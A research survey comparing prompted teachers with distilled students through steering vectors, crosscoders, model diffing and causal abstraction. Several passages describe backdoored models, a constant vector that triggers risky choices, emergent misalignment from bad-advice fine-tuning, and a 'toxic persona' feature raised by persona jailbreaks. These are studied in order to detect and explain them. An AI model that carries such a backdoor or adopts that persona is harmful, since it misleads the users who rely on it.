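All the edits below changed the activations at the last token of the shuffled prompt, starting at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. Each score is the gain in the log-probability margin for the correct answer, measured on 64 new prompts and divided by the gain in the first row.

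| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's states at this layer and all later ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct prompt's state at this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Average prompt difference, enlarged to the same strength | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Vector from the other task, same strength | 0.67 | −0.03 |
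| Random vector, same strength | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Copying in the natural state at one layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The function vector worked well, but only at 77 times the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. A vector this strong cannot be recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer.

The vector in the fifth row is the closest to an ordinary prompt-difference vector. In Llama it had very little effect, even after this enlargement. In Qwen it worked, but a vector from an unrelated task worked just as well, so its success is almost no evidence that it is specific to past tenses.

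Shih and colleagues also tried adding the function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later layer. If the model had quickly converted the vector into its own task state, the effect should have remained after the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

These experiments cover one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose that layer because steering worked well there. They edited only the final prompt token, so the models could have represented the task on earlier tokens, spread it over several states or assembled it in later layers.

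The last possibility seems quite likely. The heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, well after the layers Shih and colleagues edited. If the final token collects the task from the examples at about the depth of those heads, its state at layer 7 or 8 would contain little task information to transplant, and the natural change there would be tiny. The ratios of 77 and 26 may therefore be partly due to editing at such an early layer. Even so, if a prompt-difference vector produces French answers only at many times its natural size, its success is poor evidence that either the teacher or the student produces them that way.

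### When fine-tuning amounts to a constant vector

The best evidence that training can reduce to one direction comes from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that are not stated in its training data. For example, a model trained on distances between "City 12345" and other cities may work out that the city is London. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained low-rank adapters on a single feed-forward layer and recorded what each adapter added to each token.

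The adapters' additions nearly all lay along one line, although a rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions. Their pairwise cosines were close to 1 in absolute value, even between additions on training examples and additions on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Vectors extracted from the adapters reproduced much of the behaviour, but less reliably than the adapters did. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on all the tasks except those with a backdoor.

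A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the input. In the backdoor task, the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, always added to the last token before the answer, produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the kind used in training. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the vector works through attention. Adding $x$ to a token changes its query from $q$ to $q + W_Q x$, and its attention score with a key $k$ changes by an amount proportional to $(W_Q x)^\top k$. If this change is large only for the trigger's key, the vector affects behaviour only when the trigger is in the text. In support of this, the backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's queries in all layers.

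So even if training shifts the student's activations by the same vector on every question, its behaviour can still vary between questions. For example, a student could learn "answer in French when the user asks about nature" through such a shift.

For the city task and a similar task with unnamed functions, the obvious candidate vector is the activation on the real name minus the activation on the code name, and it also worked well in early layers. In the function task, however, it had a very low cosine similarity with the learned vectors, and learned vectors from different random seeds were not very similar to each other either. Evidently, several quite different directions can have the same effect.

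This may not apply to distilled students. The models tested here learned from examples, not from a prompted teacher, and confining an adapter to one layer probably favours simple solutions. Training can also do things that steering cannot. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that changing a block's weights alters only what the block adds to the residual stream, whereas steering after the block acts on the sum of its input and output, so the two can express different functions.

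Even when a constant vector explains the effect of training, averaging the training shifts may not find it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) studied image generators tuned by reinforcement learning. A constant vector fitted to the task recovered far more of the improvement than the average training shift did. On a text-rendering test, the part of the fitted vector perpendicular to the average shift kept 96% of the fitted vector's gain, so little of that gain depended on the average direction.

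Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested the average more directly by checking whether it predicts hidden states on new questions. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, and averaged the resulting shift in hidden states over the training prompts. They then added this average to the original model's states on unrelated questions and compared the result with the fine-tuned model's states. At layer 32 of 64, adding the average brought the states closer in direction to their fine-tuned values. At the last layer, it did not always do so.

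A single direction did not capture the whole shift, however. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the shift on each new question from the principal components of the training shifts, the match kept improving as they added components. With 128 components, the cosine reached about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last prompt token. This compares training shifts with each other, so it shows that fine-tuning moves different inputs in related ways, but not that a prompt would move them in those ways too.

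### Reading a match or a mismatch

Suppose the French student's average shift has a cosine of 0.7 with its teacher's vector, and clearly lower cosines with the vectors of unrelated prompts. This would show that training moved the student partly in the prompt's direction. To show that the student's French depends on this movement, we would need the French to disappear when we reset the student along its teacher's vector, but not when we reset it along other prompts' vectors. If the French survives the first reset, the shared direction may be a by-product of training, or the student may have another way to produce French.

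Even if the French disappears, the student may not apply the direction as the prompt does. Researchers could check this by projecting the teacher's and student's shifts onto the vector at every token. If the teacher's projection is large at the start of each sentence and the student's is constant across tokens, the student has learned the prompt's average effect but not how that effect varies between tokens.

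A low cosine is harder to interpret. It means the average shifts differ, so the hidden states at the measured tokens can't all match. But it doesn't show that the student works in a fundamentally different way, since vectors from different seeds can be dissimilar yet equally effective. The second student recommended earlier as a baseline would help here too. If the two students' shifts closely resemble each other but not the teacher's, training consistently leads to a different solution from the teacher's.

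## Model diffing: which features the prompt and the training each change

A prompt-difference vector adds together everything a prompt changes. A cosine of 0.6 between the student's average shift and its teacher's could mean that the student learned part of the prompt's effect, or all of it along with something else. Model diffing compares related models feature by feature, so it could show which parts the two shifts share. Researchers have mostly used it to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and the results below come from that setting unless stated otherwise.

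### Splitting a hidden state into features

A language model probably represents far more concepts than a hidden state has coordinates, so a single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c).$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, also called a latent, and $f_j$ is its activation on this token. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training keeps nearly all activations at zero on any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

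In the earlier example, the base state was $(10,0,0)$ and the teacher's was $(10,1,0)$. If the first axis means "a question about trees" and the second means "answer in French", an SAE would give the tree feature an activation of 10 in both runs and the French feature an activation of 1 only in the teacher's run.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to study why fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow domain made it malicious in general. They trained the SAE on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations for pretraining text, then compared the original and fine-tuned models in four steps.

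1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can bring out misalignment, and average each feature's activation.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much fine-tuning increased them.
3. Steer with each of the top 1,000, adding it to the original model and subtracting it from the fine-tuned ones.
4. Interpret the features that change the behaviour.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in the main evaluation. However, steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced a fine-tuned model's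 full pattern of misbehaviour.

This study is closer to context distillation than it first appears. The bad advice came from GPT-4o itself, prompted to answer incorrectly, and Wang and colleagues note that one could see the fine-tuning as distilling misalignment from that prompt. Prompts can also activate some of the features that training increased. In chat data, three features related to sarcasm were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant, and the toxic persona feature was strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. However, the comparison was with the unprompted original, so it doesn't show whether the prompt for bad advice activated the same features as training on its answers. (Imitating a prompted model isn't necessary for the effect either, since reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused broad misalignment.)

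An SAE trained on unprompted text may give misleading features for a prompted run. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) gave models liberal or conservative personas and applied SAE-based classifiers of truth and morality that had been trained without a persona. The classifiers' ratings of controversial statements became politically slanted. A French prompt might likewise change how features relate to each other, and the SAE could then produce a different mixture of features for reasons unrelated to French.

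### One dictionary for two models

An SAE trained on the base model has another limitation, because it has no reason to include a direction that only fine-tuning created. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models. On each token it combines the two hidden states into a single sparse code, then reconstructs each state with a separate decoder:

$$f = \sigma\big(W^{\text{base}}h^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{tuned}}h^{\text{tuned}} + c\big), \qquad \hat h^{m} = b^{m} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,m},$$

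where $m$ is either model and $\sigma$ leaves only a few activations above zero. Each feature therefore has one activation per token but a separate direction in each model. If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, its base direction should shrink to zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative decoder norm,

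$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

The score is 0.5 if both directions have length 2. It rises to 0.75 if the base direction has length 1 instead, and to 1 if the base direction is zero. Features scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 count as shared, those above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model, and those below 0.1 as specific to the base model.

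### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but the base model contained most of them too. The researchers traced the error to the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which is proportional to $\sum_j f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$.

This penalty can remove a weak direction completely. Suppose a feature with activation 1 contributes a vector of length $a$ to one model's hidden state. With penalty weight $\mu$, the best decoder length $s$ minimises

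$$(a-s)^2 + \mu s, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \max(0,\; a - \mu/2).$$

With $\mu = 1$, a contribution of 3 in the chat model gets a decoder length of 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model gets zero. The feature then looks specific to the chat model. Similarly, if a student has learned a weaker version of its teacher's "French" feature, we could wrongly conclude that it hasn't learned the feature at all.

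The penalty can also split one concept into two features. If both models represent a concept with a vector of length 2, the penalty for one shared feature is $\mu(2+2)$. The penalty for a pair of features, one for each model, is $\mu(2+0)+\mu(0+2)$, which is the same. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they find the multiple of a chat-only feature's direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Fitting the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals features the penalty removed, while fitting the reconstructed part reveals features it split.

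The fix is to replace the length penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations, at a fixed average number per token. Without the penalty, there is no direct pressure to shrink a weak direction. Two features for one concept also use up two of the limited activations instead of one. Most of the features labelled as chat-specific under this rule passed both tests.

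Minder and colleagues also tested whether the relative norm identifies features that affect behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's states and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Among the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50% near the start of the response, while adding the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the ranking did not predict which features mattered.

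Even the improved crosscoder failed to reconstruct a part of the chat model's state that, over full responses, accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured.

### Small changes after narrow training

A crosscoder can also miss a real difference because the difference is small. It has only a few active features per token, and it usually reduces its reconstruction error most by using them for content that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this for narrow fine-tuning. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and add a loss that makes the other features predict the difference between the models:

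$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (D^{\text{tuned}} - D^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2 .$$

Each $D$ is a decoder, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the non-shared features. Both models also process responses that each of them generated, so that the fine-tuned behaviour appears in the text.

The researchers tested the method on ten models that had learned things like false facts about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared features most skewed towards that model. This found a feature linked to the trained behaviour in all ten cases, while older crosscoders succeeded in four to six. Some of these features also had an effect in the base model. It correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but gave the opposite answer once the researchers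 added the baking feature. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of a model, and every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506.

The results were weaker for a cat-loving model that, like Blank and colleagues' students, had learned from number sequences. Adding its feature to the base model made the base model express affection for animals in general. By default, Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

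Another approach forces some features to belong to only one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts in artificial data, but usually with more false positives. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), this kind of partition concentrated the changes from reinforcement learning but did not fully isolate them. A "student-only" label is therefore a hypothesis to test by steering, whichever crosscoder produced it.

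### The teacher, student and base as three sources

To compare a prompt with training, we need all the runs in one dictionary. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that two separate comparisons with the base model aren't enough, because independently trained crosscoders can learn different features, and features with the same index need not match. They trained a single crosscoder on a base model, a version fine-tuned on worked solutions and a version trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning produced many features that belonged mostly to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. But their crosscoder used the length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of those features may only look new.

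Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, come closest to the comparison we want. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on a student before distillation, the same student afterwards and its teacher. The teachers were other models without a special prompt, and the training text was mathematics. In three such comparisons, no feature belonged mainly to the distilled student, and for more than 98% of frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features that belonged mainly to them, and the students acquired none of these. Where training noticeably changed the student, the student moved towards the teacher. For example, a feature that responds to the word "Wait" was active 35% less often in the distilled student than in the original student, and 34% less often in the teacher.

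To measure this, Yu and colleagues had to solve a problem with the joint code. A crosscoder gives one activation per feature, computed from all the models together, so it can't show which model made the feature active. Encoding one student on its own doesn't work either. The two students' states differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training mainly determines the sum of their encoder matrices and leaves the difference largely random. Their solution is to put the same student's state in both student slots, which cancels the difference:

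$$W_B h_s + W_O h_s = (W_B + W_O)\,h_s ,$$

where $W_B$ and $W_O$ are the encoders for the student before and after distillation. The teacher's input stays fixed, so any change in a feature comes from the student.

They also tested the method causally. Fine-tuning a student on 704 of its teacher's solutions before distillation improved the final result. When they added the feature changes from this warm-up to a student that had skipped it, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. Adding the same changes with the features shuffled lowered it to 15.9%.

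Their conclusion that distillation creates no new features is less secure. A difference of 7% to 12% in length is only about 0.5% to 1.4% of the squared length, while the crosscoders left about 18% of the students' variance unexplained. If a crosscoder missed the whole effect of distillation, its explained variance would fall by only about one percentage point. New features could therefore be in the unexplained part. Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss is meant to solve this problem.

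No published study appears to have put a prompted teacher and its prompt-free student into one crosscoder. The following is a proposed design.

1. Run the unprompted base model, the teacher and the student on the same questions and responses, and drop the prompt's own tokens.
2. Train one BatchTopK crosscoder on the three hidden states for each token, with decoders $D_B$, $D_T$ and $D_S$.
3. Add a loss for each shift, so that small changes count:

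$$\big\|\Delta^{\text{prompt}} - (D_T - D_B)z\big\|^2 + \big\|\Delta^{\text{train}} - (D_S - D_B)z\big\|^2 .$$

4. Encode each run separately by putting its state in all three slots. All three runs have the same width, so this is possible.
5. For each feature, subtract the base model's activation from the teacher's and from the student's, and steer with the features that changed most.

A simpler version would train an SAE on activation differences, using a mixture of prompt shifts and training shifts, and then encode each shift separately. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares SAEs trained on activation differences with the crosscoder. Encoding the shifts separately removes the problem of the joint code, but training on differences discards the base state, so a feature that the prompt switches off would have to appear as a new feature pointing in the opposite direction.

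The three views predict different results:

| View | Features changed by both | Changed by the prompt only | Changed by training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights can carry the prompt's effect | most, by similar amounts | few | few |
| Output training finds other routes | mostly those close to the output | many | many |
| A match appears only when trained for | most, if the loss included hidden states | many, if it did not | many, if it did not |

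The last two views imply the same result for a student trained only on outputs, so telling them apart requires a second student trained on both outputs and hidden states. A few prompt-only features would be harmless under any view. For example, the teacher may have a feature for "an instruction appears earlier in the text", which a student without a prompt doesn't need.

The result could also depend on the training data. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), fine-tuning made Llama 3.3 70B fully adopt a historical persona, but its representations of falsehoods that people believed in that era moved only 0.05 towards those of true statements. After narrow fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, representations of falsehoods associated with historical evil moved 0.28.

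### What training leaves behind on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens is a much simpler method that needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. To translate each average into words, they inserted it into a short prompt and read the model's next-token predictions. They also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model.

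The web texts were unrelated to the training data, but the average shift usually revealed what that data was about. For a cat-loving model trained on number sequences, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A GPT-5-based agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad training objective for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

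The researchers think this constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring baking. Their evidence is that resetting the shift to the base model's value raised the loss on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, lowered the loss on ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, though some models then learned the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

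A student trained only on short French answers has narrow training data in the same sense, so its activations might shift towards French even when it reads an English web page. The prompt may also cause a constant shift in the teacher, because it precedes every token the teacher reads, so the student's shift alone wouldn't distinguish the two models. A useful test would measure both shifts on unrelated text and check whether part of the student's shift is missing from the one the prompt produces.

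Without a prompt, the base model has almost no context for the first few tokens of a text, so any prompt will change its states there a lot. Subtracting the average shift that several neutral prompts of the same length cause should remove most of this effect. If the remaining prompt shift is $(0,1)$ and the training shift is $(2,1)$, for example, the student has the prompt's shift plus an extra bias of $(2,0)$.

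Researchers could then reset the student's activations along the extra direction. If the student still answers in French and its loss on ordinary text falls, the bias is probably a by-product of narrow training. If it becomes less likely to answer in French, it relies on something that the prompt doesn't provide. The training text should matter too. Askell and colleagues matched the teacher's probabilities on text from a large corpus, where an extra bias that changed the predictions would increase the loss. Training only on French answers wouldn't penalize changes to the student's predictions on other text.

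### A shared feature and the route to it

Suppose a crosscoder finds a "French" feature that both the prompt and training activate, and adding it makes the base model answer in French. This would be good evidence that the teacher and student share a variable that later layers can use. But a crosscoder trained at one layer doesn't identify which components write or read the feature, so the teacher and student could still produce or use it differently.

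## Whether the measurements can establish a shared computation

Researchers can only claim that a teacher and a student share a computation if they can tell which computation each network performs. The main proposal is causal abstraction, in which researchers accept a simple algorithm as an account of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching parts of the network. Critics reply that many incompatible algorithms pass this test, and that nearly all algorithms do if the definition of "matching parts" is flexible enough. If so, there may be no unique answer to whether the teacher and student share a computation.

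### Swapping an algorithm's variables

A simple algorithm for the French example has two variables, the answer's language and its content, and outputs the content in that language. If the language comes from a French run on a question about Norway and the content from an English run on the question about leaves, the output should be a French sentence about leaves.

To test this on a network, researchers need an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates, some of which stand for the language. They apply $\phi$ to the states of both runs, replace the English run's language coordinates with the French run's, undo $\phi$ and let the remaining layers finish the answer. Over $N$ swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy is

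$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i^{\text{network}} = y_i^{\text{algorithm}}\,\big],$$

the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If $\phi$ is a rotation, each swap is an ordinary patch of a few directions.

In these terms, the teacher and student share a computation if one algorithm fits both, with its variables in the same coordinates, and if swapping activations between their runs has the predicted effects. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the strict definition for being all or nothing, since an account can be partly right. A student will probably match its teacher only in part, so it is more useful to report how often the swaps have the predicted effects than to give a yes-or-no verdict.

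### Many accounts of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for every possible explanation of networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking for (1,0) and (0,1) separately.

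The researchers found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also found that two candidate algorithms both fitted the network perfectly, with 159 ways to place their variables in it that gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are far larger than the networks tested and perform far more tasks. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but the number fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once.

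*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for maps of unlimited complexity. Suppose a network solves a task, its hidden states always identify the input, and each possible answer has some hidden state at every layer that leads to it. Then, for a countable set of inputs, any algorithm for the task that fits into the network's layers is a perfect abstraction of the network. This is possible because $\phi$ can identify the input from the hidden state, calculate the algorithm's variables itself and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of $\phi$ can select a hidden state that leads to the predicted answer.

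They also trained maps on Pythia language models, which had to work out who receives an object in a short sentence about two people. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A similar search in the French student might "find" a language variable that exists only in the map.

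*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that steering vectors have a related problem. Adding a steering vector $v$ to a hidden state, scaled by a small $\alpha$, changes the output scores by about $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ contains the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have about the same effect on the scores. For example, if the later layers ignore the third coordinate, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,5)$ are interchangeable, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

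In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed classifiers' scores for traits such as formality and politeness, but it did change the models' outputs. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can't identify a direction from trait scores, but the full output distribution might narrow it down much more. Researchers can also record the prompt shift and the training shift, so they don't need to infer either from behaviour. The argument that behaviour can't identify a direction matters more for interpreting a mismatch between the two shifts.

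### Fixed maps and advance predictions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements nearly any algorithm if any map between the two is allowed. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it, and argue that a good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs.

Their example is a child who has to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Suppose the child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgments, the same method should work with arrows. We couldn't predict that from the child's correct answers on shapes and faces alone.

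Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A flexible map had low accuracy on names it had not seen in training. Accuracy also tracked the model's ability to do the task more closely with linear maps than with flexible ones. Restricting $\phi$ to rotations still relies on the uncertain assumption that models store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report nonlinear encodings in neural networks.

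I think the skeptical argument is also weaker for a comparison of two networks than for a single network. If all 159 placements in the XOR network also fitted a second network, we couldn't tell which algorithm either network used, but any account that was right for one would also be right for the other. Searching each network separately is risky because, with so many accounts available, the searches could find the same account in two different networks or different accounts in two identical networks.

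Because the teacher and student in context distillation share coordinates, researchers can easily avoid separate searches by fitting a rotation on the teacher, freezing it and applying it to the student. They would still be relying on assumptions, which *Position* (2026) recommends they state explicitly, including the assumption that a patch does not activate a route the network normally leaves unused. A patch that activated such a route could produce French in a way that neither the teacher nor the student does.

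### Matching the wrong context

Only a few studies of real distillation have tested whether a student's changes are specific to its teacher's context. The most relevant is *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026). Each teacher's context included a worked solution to the problem, and the students, Qwen3 models, trained on their own attempts without seeing the solution. Shrestha and Tessier measured output probabilities, not hidden states.

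On fixed text from the untrained student, they compared two changes in the log probabilities of all possible next tokens. One was the change that training made to the student. The other was the change that adding the solution made to the teacher. They then repeated the comparison with the teacher reading a different problem and its solution, while the text stayed the same. These are the results for teachers in thinking mode, in which the model normally reasons at length before answering:

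| Training data | Model size | Cosine with the right problem's direction | Excess over the wrong problem's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.38 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Mathematics | 4B | 0.40 | 0.22–0.23 |
| Mathematics | 1.7B | 0.57 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Science | 8B | 0.30 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Science | 4B | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Science | 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.40–0.41 |

The ranges cover three ways of pairing each problem with a wrong one. At 8B, most of the apparent match did not depend on the right solution. With teachers in non-thinking mode, the wrong problem's direction matched better than the right one in every setting. A larger excess also did not reliably mean a more useful solution. The excess was largest for the 1.7B model trained on science, but a student whose teacher had no solution did better than that model on all three science tests. Each condition had only one training run.

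A student can't learn to produce thousands of solutions it never sees, but it can learn whatever effect they have in common, such as a more confident style. With a fixed prompt, the student should learn exactly this common effect, so the small excess at 8B doesn't suggest that a French student would fail to match its teacher. It does show that a cosine of 0.38 can be almost entirely unspecific.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found a similar result for accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy improved by 1.8 points when its teacher had no solution, 1.7 when the teacher had another problem's answer and 3.1 when it had a polished solution. The difference between the polished solution and no solution was not statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. In this study the teacher used thinking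 mode and the student did not, so the student could learn from the teacher even without a reference. In the French example, a teacher without the prompt would start out identical to the student, so the student would learn nothing from it.

### When the prompt comes back

Wang and colleagues found that restoring the prompt to distilled students often did harm, although it might seem redundant for a student that has learned what the prompt does. For example, a medical prompt raised the accuracy of the original Llama-3.2-3B from 60.0% to 73.2%. The distilled student scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and adding the prompt made 15.7% of its correct answers wrong.

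The highest rate of overturned successes, 41.2%, is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because it comes from a navigation game that each model played once per puzzle with random sampling. The student won 63.8% of games without the prompt and 52.6% with it, so if the two results for each puzzle were independent, the prompt would appear to overturn about 47% of wins. The medical answers are better evidence because they involved no random sampling.

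This kind of harm could occur even if the student matched the teacher perfectly. Suppose the base state is $(10,0,0)$ and the prompt adds $(0,1,0)$. A perfect student produces $(10,1,0)$ without the prompt. If its attention heads still respond to the prompt as before, restoring the prompt adds $(0,1,0)$ again and gives $(10,2,0)$, a state that later layers may never have received in training. The harm would count against a shared computation if the language variable worked like a switch, since setting a switch a second time changes nothing, but nobody has shown that it works this way.

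Wang and colleagues also added a loss term that pulls the student's output with the prompt towards its output without the prompt. This term reduced harm in 12 of 14 settings. For the medical student, the share of overturned answers fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, while accuracy without the prompt barely changed. This suggests that the harm occurs mostly because training neglected inputs with the prompt, so the harm is weak evidence about how the student works without it.

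Their small case study of hidden states, on 16 puzzles in one model, suggests that doubling the prompt's effect does not fully explain the harm from restoring the context. Restoring it changed the direction of the distilled student's states less than it changed the base model's. The student may already make part of the change without the prompt, or training may have reduced its attention to the prompt. Researchers could test for doubling by subtracting the teacher's average prompt shift once from the student's states in the restored run. If doubling causes the harm, this should repair the answers, while subtracting another prompt's shift should not.

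### A combined study of the French student

A combined study could decide between the three views, though no single measurement can. It would need two prompts that give different instructions but produce similar answers. Prompt A could be "answer in one short sentence in French", and prompt B "you are a shopkeeper in Lyon who says very little". The researchers would train two students on A's outputs with different random seeds, two on B's outputs, and two on both A's outputs and hidden states. They would also reword A as "reply in French with a single brief sentence", but wouldn't need to train a student for this version.

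1. Train every student on questions about nature. Use other nature questions to choose layers and fit maps, and keep cooking questions, requests for code and long conversations for the final test.
2. Compare outputs. Keep the test questions on which all the students trained on A are about as close to their teacher as the reworded teacher is. On other questions, different hidden states may only reflect different answers.
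3. Run the original model with prompts for French, German and English, and find a rotation with a few coordinates that change the language but not the content when swapped. Freeze it before examining any student.
4. Write down the layers, thresholds and predictions, then run the final test.

As in Heyman and Vandeputte's study, the error from rewording the teacher's prompt is a realistic target for the student's scaled error $r$. If rewording alone gives an error of 0.4, a student with an error of 0.4 is as close to its teacher as we could reasonably expect.

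Prompt B tests whether a match is specific to the prompt. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average prompt shifts, and $A$ and $B$ the average training shifts of the students trained on outputs. A specificity score is

$$S = \frac{\tfrac12\big[\cos(A,a)+\cos(B,b)\big] - \tfrac12\big[\cos(A,b)+\cos(B,a)\big]}{1-\cos(a,b)} .$$

The score $S$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if both students learned the same direction. Suppose the students' cosines with their own prompts are 0.60 and 0.56, their cosines with each other's prompts are 0.50 and 0.48, and the two prompt shifts have a cosine of 0.70. Then $S = 0.09/0.30 = 0.30$, so most of the match comes from what short French answers have in common. The score is unstable if the two prompt shifts are nearly identical, because B is then too similar to A to be useful.

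These are the predictions for the final test, in middle layers. "Matched" students are the ones trained on hidden states as well as outputs.

| Measurement | Weights can carry the prompt's effect | Output training finds other routes | A match appears only when trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled error $r$ | close to the reworded prompt's for all students | high for students trained on outputs | high for students trained on outputs, low for matched students |
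| Specificity $S$ | close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 0, but higher with matched students for both prompts |
| Student's language coordinates copied into the base model | French | English | French only from matched students |
| Student reset along its teacher's vector | French disappears | French remains | French disappears only in matched students |
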